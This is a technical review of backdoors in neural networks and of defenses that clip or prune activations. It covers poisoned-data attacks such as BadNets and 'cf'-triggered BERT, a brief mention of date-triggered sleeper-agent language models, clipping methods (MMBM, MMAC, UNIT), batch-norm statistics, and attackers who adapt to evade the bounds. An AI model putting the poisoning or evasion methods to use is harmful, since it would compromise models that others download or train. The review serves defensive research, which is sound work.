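# Removing backdoors by changing activations, from classifiers to generative language models

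## Backdoors, activations and what purification means

A backdoor is a behavior that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a rare word, a phrase, a writing style or a small image pattern. In the language models that researchers call sleeper agents, it can be an ordinary circumstance, such as the date. On all other inputs, a backdoored model performs about as well as a clean one, so testing its accuracy on held-out examples doesn't reveal the backdoor. The risk is practical because many users of large models did not train them. They pay a cloud service for the training, or they download weights from a public repository and adapt them.

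Defenders can clean the training data if they have it, retrain the model, or screen what users send to it. Activation-space purification instead leaves the weights as they are and changes the numbers that the model computes between input and output, so that the model handles a triggered input as if the trigger were absent. Researchers built these methods first for image classifiers and then for text classifiers. It is much less clear whether they work for models that write open-ended text, partly because these models don't pick one answer from a short list as classifiers do.

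### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, did this to a network that classifies US traffic signs as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They copied stop-sign pictures from the training set, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, labeled the copies "speed limit" and added them to the training set. The trained network labeled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck to it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

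Nothing here requires a special training algorithm. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the poisoned training as

$$\theta_p=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x;\theta),y)+L(f(x^*;\theta),y_b)\big]$$

where $x$ is a clean example with its true label $y$, $x^*$ is an example with the trigger, $y_b$ is the label the attacker wants, and $L$ measures the model's error. The first term is ordinary training. The second ties the trigger to the attacker's label. The two need not conflict much, since the clean examples do not contain the trigger.

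The standard example of a backdoor trigger in text is the string "cf". Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, planted a backdoor in BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, by inserting rare strings such as "cf" into half of their poisoning examples. They then trained the model further on clean film reviews, as a victim would. The model gave a test sentence calling a film "lifeless" a 0.10% chance of being positive, but 100% when "cf" was inserted before "lifeless". Across all their data settings, their two attack methods made the model classify at least 99.8% of negative sentences as positive, while accuracy on untouched sentences stayed between 92.2% and 93.1% (an unpoisoned model scored 92.9%). The string has to be rare because a common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor in unrelated sentences, where someone would notice,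 and the victim's own training would probably overwrite the backdoor.

Someone who suspects the trigger "cf" can filter for it, but other triggers have no fixed string to find. In *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) give the example of an exam question whose mock-Elizabethan style is the trigger. In *BadActs*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a defense that deletes words that make a sentence improbable. A backdoor triggered by biblical style still succeeded on 88% to 94% of triggered inputs, depending on the dataset, and that failure is a large part of the case for looking inside the model.

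### Activations, hidden states and logits

A neuron in a network multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds them up with a learned constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The resulting number is its activation. A layer is a group of neurons that the network computes in the same step, and for layer $i$ Gu and colleagues write the whole vector of activations as

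$$a_i=\phi(w_i a_{i-1}+b_i)$$

with the input itself as $a_0$. Weights stay fixed after training, whereas activations differ for every input.

In the traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the image for local patterns) that were active only when the trigger was in the picture. The remaining neurons behaved the same either way. The researchers then multiplied the incoming weights of the three groups by 20 and retrained the final layers on Swedish signs. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger fell to 45.1%, compared with 61.6% without the multiplication. Clean accuracy fell less, from 74.9% to 68.3%. Making these activations larger therefore strengthened the backdoor, and activation-space defenses are based on the assumption that reducing them will weaken it.

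Language models mostly use an architecture called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Every layer then outputs a new vector for each token, its hidden state. A layer does not replace the previous hidden state but adds to it, as the formula in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) shows:

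$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}}+\Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

The first addition comes from attention, which moves information between tokens, and the second from a feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds persists until another layer removes it, so a change that the trigger causes in an early layer can still be present at the end. Such a change could be in many places. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per hidden state, or 131,072 numbers for every token.

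Researchers use the word "neuron" in different ways. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) reserve it for the values that come straight out of a nonlinear function, and call the coordinates of a hidden state "dimensions". Yi and colleagues call those coordinates neurons as well. "Activation" covers both, but the difference matters to a defender. Elhage and colleagues note that, setting normalization layers aside, one could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream, adjust the surrounding matrices to match, and get the same model, so no single coordinate has to mean anything. Inside the feed-forward network, the nonlinear function acts on each number separately, which rules out such rotations and makes individual neurons more likely to have a meaning of their own. A defense that corrects hidden states one coordinate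 at a time relies on the trigger's effect showing up in particular coordinates, which may well happen but which the architecture does not guarantee.

A classifier's last layer turns the final vector $h$ into one score, or logit, per class. The logit for class $c$ is $w_c^\top h+b_c$, where each class has its own weights $w_c$ and bias $b_c$. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by their total, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. In a BERT classifier like the one Kurita and colleagues attacked, $h$ is the hidden state of a single marker token that stands for the whole sentence.

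A generative model does nearly the same arithmetic with far more options. It takes the final hidden state at the last position, because only that one is computed from the entire text so far, normalizes it, and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the resulting logits into a distribution over the next token. The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, as Ferrando and colleagues explain.

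### What the defender has to work with

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, set out assumptions about the defender of an image classifier that later work has mostly kept. The defender receives a finished model and does not know whether anyone has attacked it or what the trigger is. The defender cannot access the training data, because they are private or were not kept, and has no clean model for the same task to compare with. The defender can collect a small set of trigger-free examples that covers every class. Yi and colleagues make nearly the same assumptions for text classifiers and add that the defender does not know the target label, the class that the attacker makes the model assign to triggered inputs.

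Changing activations also requires white-box access, meaning that the defender can inspect and alter the model's internals. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defends this assumption by arguing that the defender typically deploys or hosts the model, which seems right for a company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), by contrast, the defender has downloaded a model but can only send it inputs and read the replies. That is unnecessarily strict for someone who has the weight files, but it fits a customer who uses a model through a web service and so cannot purify its activations.

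### Detection and purification

People use "backdoor defense" for three jobs that are easy to confuse. One is to find out whether a model has a backdoor. For each class, Wang and colleagues' detector searches for inputs that push that class's logit as far as possible above the others, and it flags a class if this margin is unusually large. The detector needs no clean examples. If it finds a backdoor and another model is available, the user can switch to that model.

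Another kind of defence catches triggered inputs while the model is running. *SpecGuard* (2026) does this for language models that use speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small draft model propose tokens that the large model accepts or rejects. The defender logs how often tokens are accepted and compares this rate with the rate on ordinary traffic. The idea is that a clean draft model has not learned the planted response and so will not propose it, which lowers the acceptance rate. The system can then refuse a suspicious input, which stops the attack but leaves the user without an answer.

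Purification has a stricter goal: the model should give the correct answer for the triggered input. It should classify the stop sign with a yellow square as a stop sign, and a negative review containing "cf" as negative. Some authors also use "purifying the model" to mean removing the backdoor permanently, as *Plato's Form* (2026) does for language models. Activation-space purification leaves the backdoor in the weights, so the correction has to run every time the model does.

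Three percentages measure how well this works. Suppose a classifier sorts news articles into four topics, the attacker's target label is "sports", and the test uses ten articles, none about sports.

| Ten articles | True topic | "Sports" | Another wrong topic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger, no defense | 9 | 0 | 1 | Clean accuracy 90% |
| Trigger, no defense | 0 | 10 | 0 | ASR 100%, poisoned accuracy 0% |
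| Trigger, defense on | 5 | 2 | 3 | ASR 20%, poisoned accuracy 50% |
| No trigger, defense on | 8 | 0 | 2 | Clean accuracy 80% |

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns the target label, and poisoned accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns their true label. ASR alone overstates how well the defense in the table works. ASR drops from 100% to 20%, but three articles went from one wrong topic to another, and the model lost one correct answer on clean text.

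With only two classes, any triggered input that isn't given the attacker's target label gets the correct one. For film reviews with a rare-word trigger, Yi and colleagues report a poisoned accuracy of 81.14% and an ASR of 18.86%, which add up to exactly 100%. For news articles in four classes with a sentence-structure trigger, they report 72.51% and 11.84%, so nearly 16% of the triggered articles got a label that was neither the attacker's nor the correct one. With more than two classes, a low ASR can therefore mean that the defense restored the correct label or only that it changed the attacker's label to another wrong one.

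In practice, neither measure spans the full range from 0 to 100. The unpoisoned model of Kurita and colleagues put 4.2% of negative sentences with trigger words in the positive class through ordinary mistakes. Models without any backdoor averaged only 85.1% on the triggered inputs of Yi and colleagues, who suggest that rewriting a text in another style or syntax can distort what its label should be. A purification method that reached 85% on those inputs would have done about as well as could be expected.

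### What the classifier defenses take for granted

The defenses built for classifiers share five assumptions. For a model that generates text, each is an open question.

1. Are the activations of a triggered input abnormal? Gu and colleagues found this in an image network, and Yi and colleagues found that a trigger shifted some coordinates in a BERT classifier while leaving others almost unchanged. The latter describe their finding as an empirical observation whose mechanism needs more study, so it is no proof that every backdoor must work this way.

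2. Are normal activations bounded? Clipping, which replaces a value beyond some limit with the limit itself, is harmless only if clean inputs rarely need values outside it.

3. Does a clean reference exist? A few examples of every class give a fair picture of what a sign classifier does. A model that answers arbitrary requests has no such list of classes to cover. And if the trigger is a date, the defender has to know which examples count as trigger-free.

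4. Is there one target label? Even classifiers can break this assumption. In one attack by Gu and colleagues the trigger turned each handwritten digit into the next one up, and Wang and colleagues note that such attacks get past defenses which expect a single target. In generative tasks, as Zhao and colleagues observe, there is no limited set of labels to begin with.

5. Does the model make one decision per input? A classifier does. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 decisions, and every chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a slightly wrong correction can affect everything that follows it, and so can one harmful token that the defense missed.

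## Upper bounds on activations in image classifiers

Some neurons in the traffic-sign network of Gu and colleagues were active only when the trigger was in the picture. Clipping uses this by setting an upper bound on each neuron's activation that ordinary pictures rarely reach. The defender can choose the bounds from a few clean pictures of each class, without guessing what the trigger looks like.

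In small image classifiers, upper bounds on activations remove most backdoors and reduce clean accuracy by two or three percentage points. They work badly against a trigger that slightly changes the activations of many neurons.

### Why triggers cause large activations

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on German traffic signs with a small square as the trigger. They summarized the activations in its last convolutional layer by their sum, the square root of their summed squares, and their largest value. All three rose when the trigger was present, and the largest value rose most. The trigger seemed to act through a few very high activations rather than a general increase.

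They then removed the neurons with the highest activations. This reduced ASR only from 81.61% to 48.42%, while clean accuracy fell from 96.91% to 95.21%. A stricter threshold lowered ASR to 42.99% and clean accuracy to 91.38%. Removing a neuron also removes its contribution to classifying clean images. An upper bound on its activation does less damage because the neuron still works normally below the bound.

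In *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues explain the high activations as a kind of overfitting. Pictures of birds differ in species, angle and lighting, but the trigger looks the same in every poisoned picture. The network learns it easily, and has to react to it strongly enough to outweigh everything in the picture that points to the true class. Because the same pattern comes up with the same label again and again, the reaction becomes abnormally strong: the target class's logit rises and the logits of the other classes fall. The result is an unusually large margin, which for class $c$ is

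$$m_c(x)=g_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}g_k(x)$$

where $g_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$ for input $x$.

A linear classifier shows where the extra margin comes from. Suppose that training has made the correct label win by at least $\tau$ on every training example. Let $x_s$ be a clean picture of class $s$, and let the attacker add a pattern $v$ to it and label it $t$. Then

$$g_s(x_s)-g_t(x_s)\ge\tau,\qquad g_t(x_s+v)-g_s(x_s+v)\ge\tau$$

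Because the logits are linear, adding the two lines cancels $x_s$ and leaves

$$g_t(v)-g_s(v)\ge 2\tau$$

The trigger has to cancel the true class's lead of $\tau$ and then build a lead of $\tau$ for the target, a total change of $2\tau$, which is twice the margin that training guarantees for an ordinary example. But this argument compares two minimum values and doesn't prove that the actual margins differ. Real networks also aren't linear, so the evidence for large margins is mostly experimental. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a small network on points in a plane, with 500 points in each of three classes. Ten poisoned points were enough for an ASR of 92% and a visibly inflated margin for the target class. With 100, the ASR was 99% and the margin was larger still.

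A clean network can also have large margins, because it can be overconfident about a class that is much more common than the others in its training data. A large margin therefore doesn't prove that someone attacked the model, and the MM-BD detector raises a false alarm if the imbalance is severe. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, used ceilings against this kind of overfitting too. On a very unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color pictures in ten classes, accuracy rose from 73.36% to 80.98%. Ceilings therefore seem to counter overconfidence in general, which fits the explanation.

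### The lowest ceilings that keep the model accurate

Most image classifiers use the ReLU function, which turns negative sums into zero and passes positive sums on unchanged. Its output has a floor but no ceiling. The mitigation step of MM-BD, which later papers call MMBM, adds one:

$$\bar h_\ell(x)=\min\{h_\ell(x),z_\ell\}$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the vector of activations in layer $\ell$, and $z_\ell$ contains one upper bound for each neuron. The minimum applies to each neuron separately. In a convolutional layer, neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image share a bound.

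The bounds should be low enough to disable the backdoor, but the defender has no triggered pictures to test them on. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the lowest bounds that the clean pictures allow:

$$\min_Z\sum_\ell\|z_\ell\|_2\quad\text{subject to clean-set accuracy}\ge\pi$$

where $Z$ is the collection of all the bounds and $\pi$ is 0.95 in their experiments. In practice they use gradient descent to minimize

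$$\frac{1}{|D||Y|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{c\in Y}\big[\bar g_c(x;Z)-g_c(x)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_\ell\|z_\ell\|_2$$

where $D$ is the clean set, $Y$ the list of classes, and $\bar g_c$ the logit after clipping. The first term keeps the logits on clean pictures close to what they were, and the second pushes the bounds down. The bounds start out too high to change anything. Whenever the clipped network still classifies at least 95% of the clean set correctly, the procedure increases $\lambda$ and so pushes harder, and otherwise it decreases $\lambda$.

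Matching the old logits has two advantages over training on the labels. Each picture provides ten target numbers instead of one. The procedure also can't reduce its error by increasing the correct class's margin over the others, which would be a new form of overfitting on a small set of pictures.

The bounds can be limited to some of a network's layers. For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues bounded the first, fifth and ninth convolutional layers. MMBM can also be used without knowing the target label. They applied it to ten networks in which every class was the target for pictures from some other class, and the average attack success rate afterward was 1.7%, with clean accuracy at 89.3%.

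### One neuron, with invented numbers

For example, a classifier might have two classes, cat and truck, where truck is the attacker's target. One neuron adds 0.5 to the truck logit and subtracts 0.1 from the cat logit for each unit of activation. Its activation rarely goes above 4 on clean pictures, so the defender sets its bound to 4. Its activation reaches 20 on a picture of a cat with the trigger.

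| Picture | Activation | Cat and truck logits, no bound | Cat and truck logits, bound of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, no trigger | 1 | 5.9 and 1.5 | 5.9 and 1.5 |
| Truck, no trigger | 5 | 0.5 and 7.5 | 0.6 and 7.0 |
| Cat with trigger | 20 | 4.0 and 11.0 | 5.6 and 3.0 |

The network classifies the triggered cat as a truck by a margin of 7 without the bound, but correctly as a cat by a margin of 2.6 with it. The bound doesn't affect the clean cat. The clean truck slightly exceeds the bound, so its margin shrinks a little, but the network still classifies it as a truck.

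Each unit of activation moves the margin by 0.6 toward truck. If the neuron can reach 20, it can add up to 12 to truck's margin, and a bound of 4 reduces this maximum to 2.4. With this bound, the average squared change of the two logits on the clean truck is only 0.13. Lowering the bound to 2 would remove only another 1.2 of possible margin but raise the squared change to 1.17. The bound stops falling somewhere around here because a lower one would change the logits on clean pictures too much.

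Neurons that can take negative values also need a lower bound. In *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) applied both upper and lower bounds to a network with LeakyReLU, which lets negative values through at a tenth of their size. This cut ASR from 99.98% to 4.77%. BadActs, the defense for text classifiers by Yi and colleagues, also uses lower bounds.

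### Limiting the margin itself

If backdoors produce large margins, penalizing large bounds is a roundabout way to fight them. The same group's next method, Maximum-Margin Activation Clipping (MMAC), penalizes the margins directly. In *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation* the quantity to minimize is

$$\frac{1}{|D||Y|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{c\in Y}\big[\bar f_c(x;Z)-f_c(x)\big]^2+\frac{\lambda}{|Y|}\sum_{c\in Y}\frac{1}{J_c}\sum_{j=1}^{J_c}\max_{x_{jc}}\Big[\bar f_c(x_{jc};Z)-\max_{k\ne c}\bar f_k(x_{jc};Z)\Big]$$

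where $f_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $\bar f_c$ the same logit after clipping. The first term is the one from MMBM. The second finds inputs that make each class win by as much as possible and penalizes the size of the win.

The procedure alternates between two steps. With the bounds fixed, it starts from random inputs and changes their pixels by gradient ascent until the margin stops growing. It does this $J_c$ times for each class (50 in the CIFAR-10 experiments), because different starting points can lead to different peaks and a backdoor could use any of them. It then holds these inputs fixed and adjusts the bounds to lower the margins. The defender doesn't know the target class, so the penalty covers every class, and the method therefore needs a list of classes. The search is slow, and MMAC takes about 274 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 25 for MMBM.

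The Maximum-Margin Defense Framework (MMDF) runs the original and the clipped network side by side. Let $c^*$ be the class that the original network chooses. As Wang and colleagues define it, MMDF computes

$$S(x)=m_{c^*}(x)-\bar m_{c^*}(x)$$

where $\bar m$ is the margin after clipping. Clipping should barely change the margin of a clean picture but take a lot away from a triggered one. The defender fits a normal distribution to the values of $S$ on the clean set and flags an input if a value that high would have a probability below 0.005. An input without a flag keeps the original network's label. For a flagged input, the defender either refuses to answer or takes the clipped network's best class other than $c^*$.

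In the example above, $S$ is 0 for the clean cat, 0.6 for the clean truck and 9.6 for the triggered cat. If $S$ had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 on clean pictures, the cutoff would be about 0.97 and MMDF would flag only the triggered cat. The clean truck would keep its original logits, so MMDF can undo some of the harm that clipping does to clean pictures.

### What the first-order argument explains

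The appendix of *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation* gives a mathematical reason why MMAC could work. Write $\phi_s$ and $\phi_t$ for the logits of the true class $s$ and the target class $t$, with a bar for their values after clipping. The attacker adds a small pattern $\delta$ to a picture $x_s$. If training separated both the clean and the poisoned pictures by more than $\tau$, then the pattern must move the difference $\phi_t-\phi_s$ from below $-\tau$ to above $\tau$. For a small $\delta$ this change is roughly the pattern times the gradient, so

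$$\delta^\top\big(\nabla\phi_t(x_s)-\nabla\phi_s(x_s)\big)>2\tau$$

which is the linear result again. After clipping, the same approximation and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limit the target's lead on the triggered picture to roughly

$$\bar\phi_t(x_s)-\bar\phi_s(x_s)+\|\delta\|\,\|\nabla\bar\phi_t(x_s)\|-\delta^\top\nabla\bar\phi_s(x_s)$$

(The published formula has a plus sign before the class-$s$ logit, which contradicts the definition it starts from.) If this expression is negative, the trigger fails. Clipping leaves $\phi_s$ and its gradient almost unchanged, because $x_s$ is an ordinary picture of class $s$ and the first term of the objective protects it. But the target's logit can fall, because $x_s$ isn't a picture of class $t$, and the target's gradient can shrink, because a neuron at its bound no longer responds to small changes.

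Wang, Miller and Kesidis claim only that the two reductions may be large enough to make the attack fail. Their argument also doesn't match how bounds normally work. It uses gradients at the clean picture, where most neurons should be below their bounds and so unaffected by clipping. In the cat example, the neuron has an activation of 1 and a bound of 4, so its gradient is the same with and without the bound. The bound has an effect only when the trigger pushes the activation past 4, which an approximation around the clean picture can't show. At best, the argument covers bounds so tight that they already affect clean pictures.

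### Results on CIFAR-10

The main comparison uses CIFAR-10 and 50 clean images per class, or 500 in all. Its six attacks are quite different from each other:

- "Chessboard" brightens every other pixel by 3/255 of the full range.
- "BadNet" pastes a 3×3 patch of random pixels onto the picture.
- "Blend" mixes the same kind of patch into the picture at 20% strength.
- "WaNet" bends the whole picture slightly.
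- "Input-aware" uses a generator that makes a different trigger for every picture.
- "Clean-label" poisons only pictures that already belong to the target class, so no training label is wrong.

Wang and colleagues report these attack success rates, in percent:

| Attack | No defense | MMBM | MMAC | MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 99.26 | 81.77 | 26.19 | 0.45 |
| BadNet | 99.41 | 1.49 | 2.21 | 0.09 |
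| Blend | 95.08 | 3.45 | 4.00 | 1.24 |
| WaNet | 96.25 | 9.85 | 4.24 | 2.66 |
| Input-aware | 94.26 | 1.57 | 1.70 | 3.37 |
| Clean-label | 94.13 | 1.79 | 1.74 | 0.01 |

For BadNet, clean accuracy falls from 91.63% to 89.12% with MMBM, 88.42% with MMAC and 89.42% with MMDF. Poisoned accuracy rises from 0.57% to between 83% and 87%, so the network classifies most triggered pictures correctly. Clipping a network without a backdoor lowers accuracy by about the same amount, from 91.41% to between 87% and 89%.

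Apart from the chessboard, the older and simpler MMBM does about as well as MMAC, which is clearly better only on WaNet. Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are idle on clean images and then retrains the network, left an ASR of 86.49% on BadNet even with 500 images per class. Wang and colleagues found neurons with high activations on both clean and triggered images. Removing only idle neurons leaves these in place.

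MMBM did less well when another group ran it. Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *PAD-FT*, used the default settings of a public benchmark. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, MMBM left an ASR of 28.07% for BadNets, 29.11% for a blended trigger and 20.20% for WaNet. With 5% poisoned, the ASRs were between 10% and 14%. On CIFAR-100, they were below 1% at both rates. The figures in the table above therefore don't hold for every CIFAR-10 network.

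In the same experiments, the researchers also computed the bounds without a separate clean set. They used the 2,500 pictures from the poisoned training data on which the network had the lowest error. The results were almost the same as with MMBM (28.13% for BadNets at 10% poisoning). This only helps a defender who has the training data, but it suggests that the clean set doesn't have to be perfect.

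### Why the chessboard survives

MMBM did even worse against the chessboard pattern in its first tests. Wang and colleagues found that with 20 clean images per class, it lowered the ASR only from 99.9% to 99.5%. With 500 per class, the average ASR was still 53.1%.

To see why, they computed two sets of bounds for the first convolutional layer. They computed one from clean pictures in the usual way, and the other from triggered pictures with the target label, to show how much activation the backdoor needs. Some filters needed far more than the clean bounds allowed for BadNet, but the two sets were nearly the same for the chessboard trigger. Capping activations at the clean bounds therefore removes very little of the activation that the chessboard trigger produces.

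Their likely explanation is that the network detects the chessboard through small changes in many neurons. In the cat-and-truck example, suppose a trigger raises four neurons of the kind described there from 1 to 4. Each moves the margin 1.8 toward truck, for a total of 7.2. Cat was ahead by 4.4, so the network now classifies the picture as a truck, even though no neuron has exceeded its bound.

How widely a trigger's changes are spread across the picture seems to matter, rather than their overall size. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the square root of the summed squared changes is about 0.46 for the chessboard and about 0.51 for another trigger in the same experiments, which brightens a single pixel by 75/255. Yet with 20 images per class, MMBM cut the single-pixel attack's success rate from 91.3% to 9.0% and hardly affected the chessboard attack.

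The chessboard backdoor can still be detected from the margin. When the attack worked on images from all other classes, the MM-BD detector found the backdoor and its target in 90% of the networks. This may be why MMAC does better than MMBM here, since MMAC can lower the bounds on neurons that are harmless individually but produce a large margin together. But MMAC isn't reliable. Its average ASR of 26.19% has a standard deviation of 36.49 points, so it must have repaired some networks almost completely and left others with most of the backdoor.

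MMDF lowers the ASR to 0.45%, but poisoned accuracy is only 67.35%. Nearly a third of the chessboard pictures end up with a label that is neither the attacker's nor the correct one. The rule for flagged inputs explains much of this, because it forbids the original label whether or not clipping has recovered the right one. MMDF is good enough for blocking the attack, but it is much weaker as purification than one would expect from the ASR.

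MMAC sometimes works against the chessboard pattern. Wang and colleagues found that MMAC cut ASR from 89.64% to 2.42% when the attacker used the pattern to make the classifier label every class as the next one on the list. With only one source class and one target, ASR was still 57.96% after MMAC. They don't explain the difference, so the explanation based on many small changes is probably incomplete.

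### UNIT: a different starting point for each neuron

In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images under eleven attacks. They found that the 1% of neurons in one layer that mattered most for the triggered images had much higher activations when the trigger was present. The effect of some attacks was hard to see across the whole layer but still visible in these neurons.

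UNIT records each neuron's activations on clean images and initially sets its upper bound four standard deviations above the mean. It then tightens all the bounds together by minimizing the classification error plus a penalty on their total size. It uses a fifth of the clean images to check accuracy, halving the penalty's weight if accuracy has fallen by more than two percentage points and doubling it otherwise. Unlike MMBM and MMAC, UNIT trains on the labels and doesn't try to preserve the original logits.

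Tightening each neuron's bound individually matters. Cheng and colleagues also tested a single rule for all neurons against DFST, an attack whose trigger is a sunshine effect over the whole picture. With every bound at 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, clean accuracy was about 90%, but ASR was still 20%. Lowering the bounds to 1.5 standard deviations cut ASR to 4% but also cut clean accuracy to 40%. UNIT also reached an ASR of 4%, with a clean accuracy of 91.6%. High activations are evidently necessary for ordinary pictures in some neurons but not in others, and a single cutoff can't distinguish between these neurons.

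UNIT reduced average ASR from 98.39% to 3.20% across fourteen attacks on CIFAR-10, while average clean accuracy fell from 94.26% to 91.77%. It used 2,500 pictures, which is 5% of the training data and five times as many as MMAC used. With 50 pictures in total, average ASR was 8.41% and clean accuracy was 87.57%. The attacks don't include the chessboard, so these averages don't show whether UNIT would handle it better.

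UNIT was weakest against Adap-Blend, an attack designed to make triggered and clean pictures produce similar activations. UNIT left an ASR of 15.03% with 2,500 pictures and 58.57% with 50. It also fell short against two recent clean-label attacks. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the activations of poisoned and clean pictures differ too little in those attacks, which is essentially the chessboard problem again.

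In their overfitting explanation, Wang and colleagues argue that ReLU particularly helps backdoors because its output has no upper limit. Cheng and colleagues also trained a network with the sigmoid function, whose output never exceeds 1, and the BadNets attack still succeeded on 99.80% of triggered pictures. UNIT reduced the success rate to 5.31%, compared with 0.78% for ReLU. Backdoors evidently don't need unlimited activations, although clipping seems to work best when activations are unlimited.

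Cheng and colleagues also tested UNIT on a vision transformer, which has the same basic architecture as language models but takes pieces of an image as input instead of words. Bounding activations in the attention layers cut ASR from 100% to 5.78% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.23 points. This shows that clipping isn't limited to convolutional networks, but the test covered only one attack, which used a visible patch, on a model that still had only ten possible answers.

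### Attackers who know about the bounds

An attacker who controls the training can try to keep the trigger's activations low. In the first such attempt, Wang and colleagues retrained backdoored networks to shrink the target class's largest margin, which was enough to fool their detector. MMBM still reduced average ASR to 2.3%, so shrinking the margin didn't by itself hide the high activations.

Cheng and colleagues penalized the average squared difference between clean and triggered activations. The difference shrank to about a seventieth of its original size, yet UNIT still reduced ASR to about 1%. This may be an easy test, because a few neurons can stay well above their bounds even when the average difference over the whole network is tiny.

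Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who has the defender's clean pictures, computes the same bounds, and penalizes every activation that exceeds them. At the strongest setting, the ASR was 53.08% after MMAC but only 2.28% after MMDF. However, the network's clean accuracy at that setting was 77.77% before any defense, which could make a user suspicious. The chessboard gets past MMBM without the defender's pictures or control over the training, and the network's clean accuracy is 91.26%.

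## Batch-normalization statistics and what transformers lack

Clipping bounds come only from clean pictures, and the chessboard trigger gets past them by keeping each neuron within its normal range. Many image networks also store two numbers that summarize their training data for each channel, the group of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image. If an attacker poisoned the training data, these numbers reflect the poisoned pictures too, and a defender can compare them with numbers computed from clean pictures. Language models normalize their activations differently and don't store such numbers.

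### What a batch-normalization layer stores

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that speeds up training by giving each channel a standard mean and spread. For a value $x$ in one channel, it computes

$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-m}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the channel's mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learns, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the layer computes $m$ and $v$ from the current mini-batch, the set of pictures that the network processes together. In use, the answer for one picture shouldn't depend on which other pictures happen to be in the batch. The finished network therefore uses fixed values, which are averages over many training batches.

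Suppose that a share $\rho$ of the training pictures has the trigger, and that the trigger raises a channel's mean by $\Delta$ without changing its variance. If the channel has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ on clean pictures, the stored values are roughly

$$m=\mu+\rho\Delta,\qquad v=\sigma^2+\rho(1-\rho)\Delta^2$$

For example, suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean pictures, and the trigger raises its values by 8. If 10% of the training pictures are poisoned, the network stores a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 2.6. If 1% are poisoned, it stores 2.08 and 1.28, which are much closer to the clean values. A channel that doesn't react to the trigger has $\Delta=0$, so its stored values match the clean ones at any poisoning rate.

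### Comparing stored statistics with clean ones

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, use this mismatch to choose which channels to remove. The defender runs the clean set through the network and computes each channel's mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The method treats the clean pair and the stored pair as two normal distributions and measures how far apart they are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

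$$D=\ln\frac{\sqrt v}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-m)^2}{2v}-\frac12$$

$D$ is zero if the two pairs agree. In the example, it is 0.58 with 10% poisoning and 0.05 with 1%. The defender then computes the mean and standard deviation of $D$ within each layer and removes every channel whose $D$ is more than three standard deviations above the layer's mean. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the cutoff is four. The procedure requires no retraining and took 0.39 seconds on a ResNet-18, a common image network.

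With 500 clean pictures and 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, this statistics-based pruning reduced ASR from 94–100% to 0.64–7.03% across seven attacks, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point for each. The paper's text gives an ASR below 1% for all seven attacks, but its table shows this for only two. On the network with an ordinary BadNets trigger, removing the neurons with the highest activations, as Xu and colleagues did, left the ASR at 100%, so the stored statistics were evidently a much better guide to the right channels than the size of the activations.

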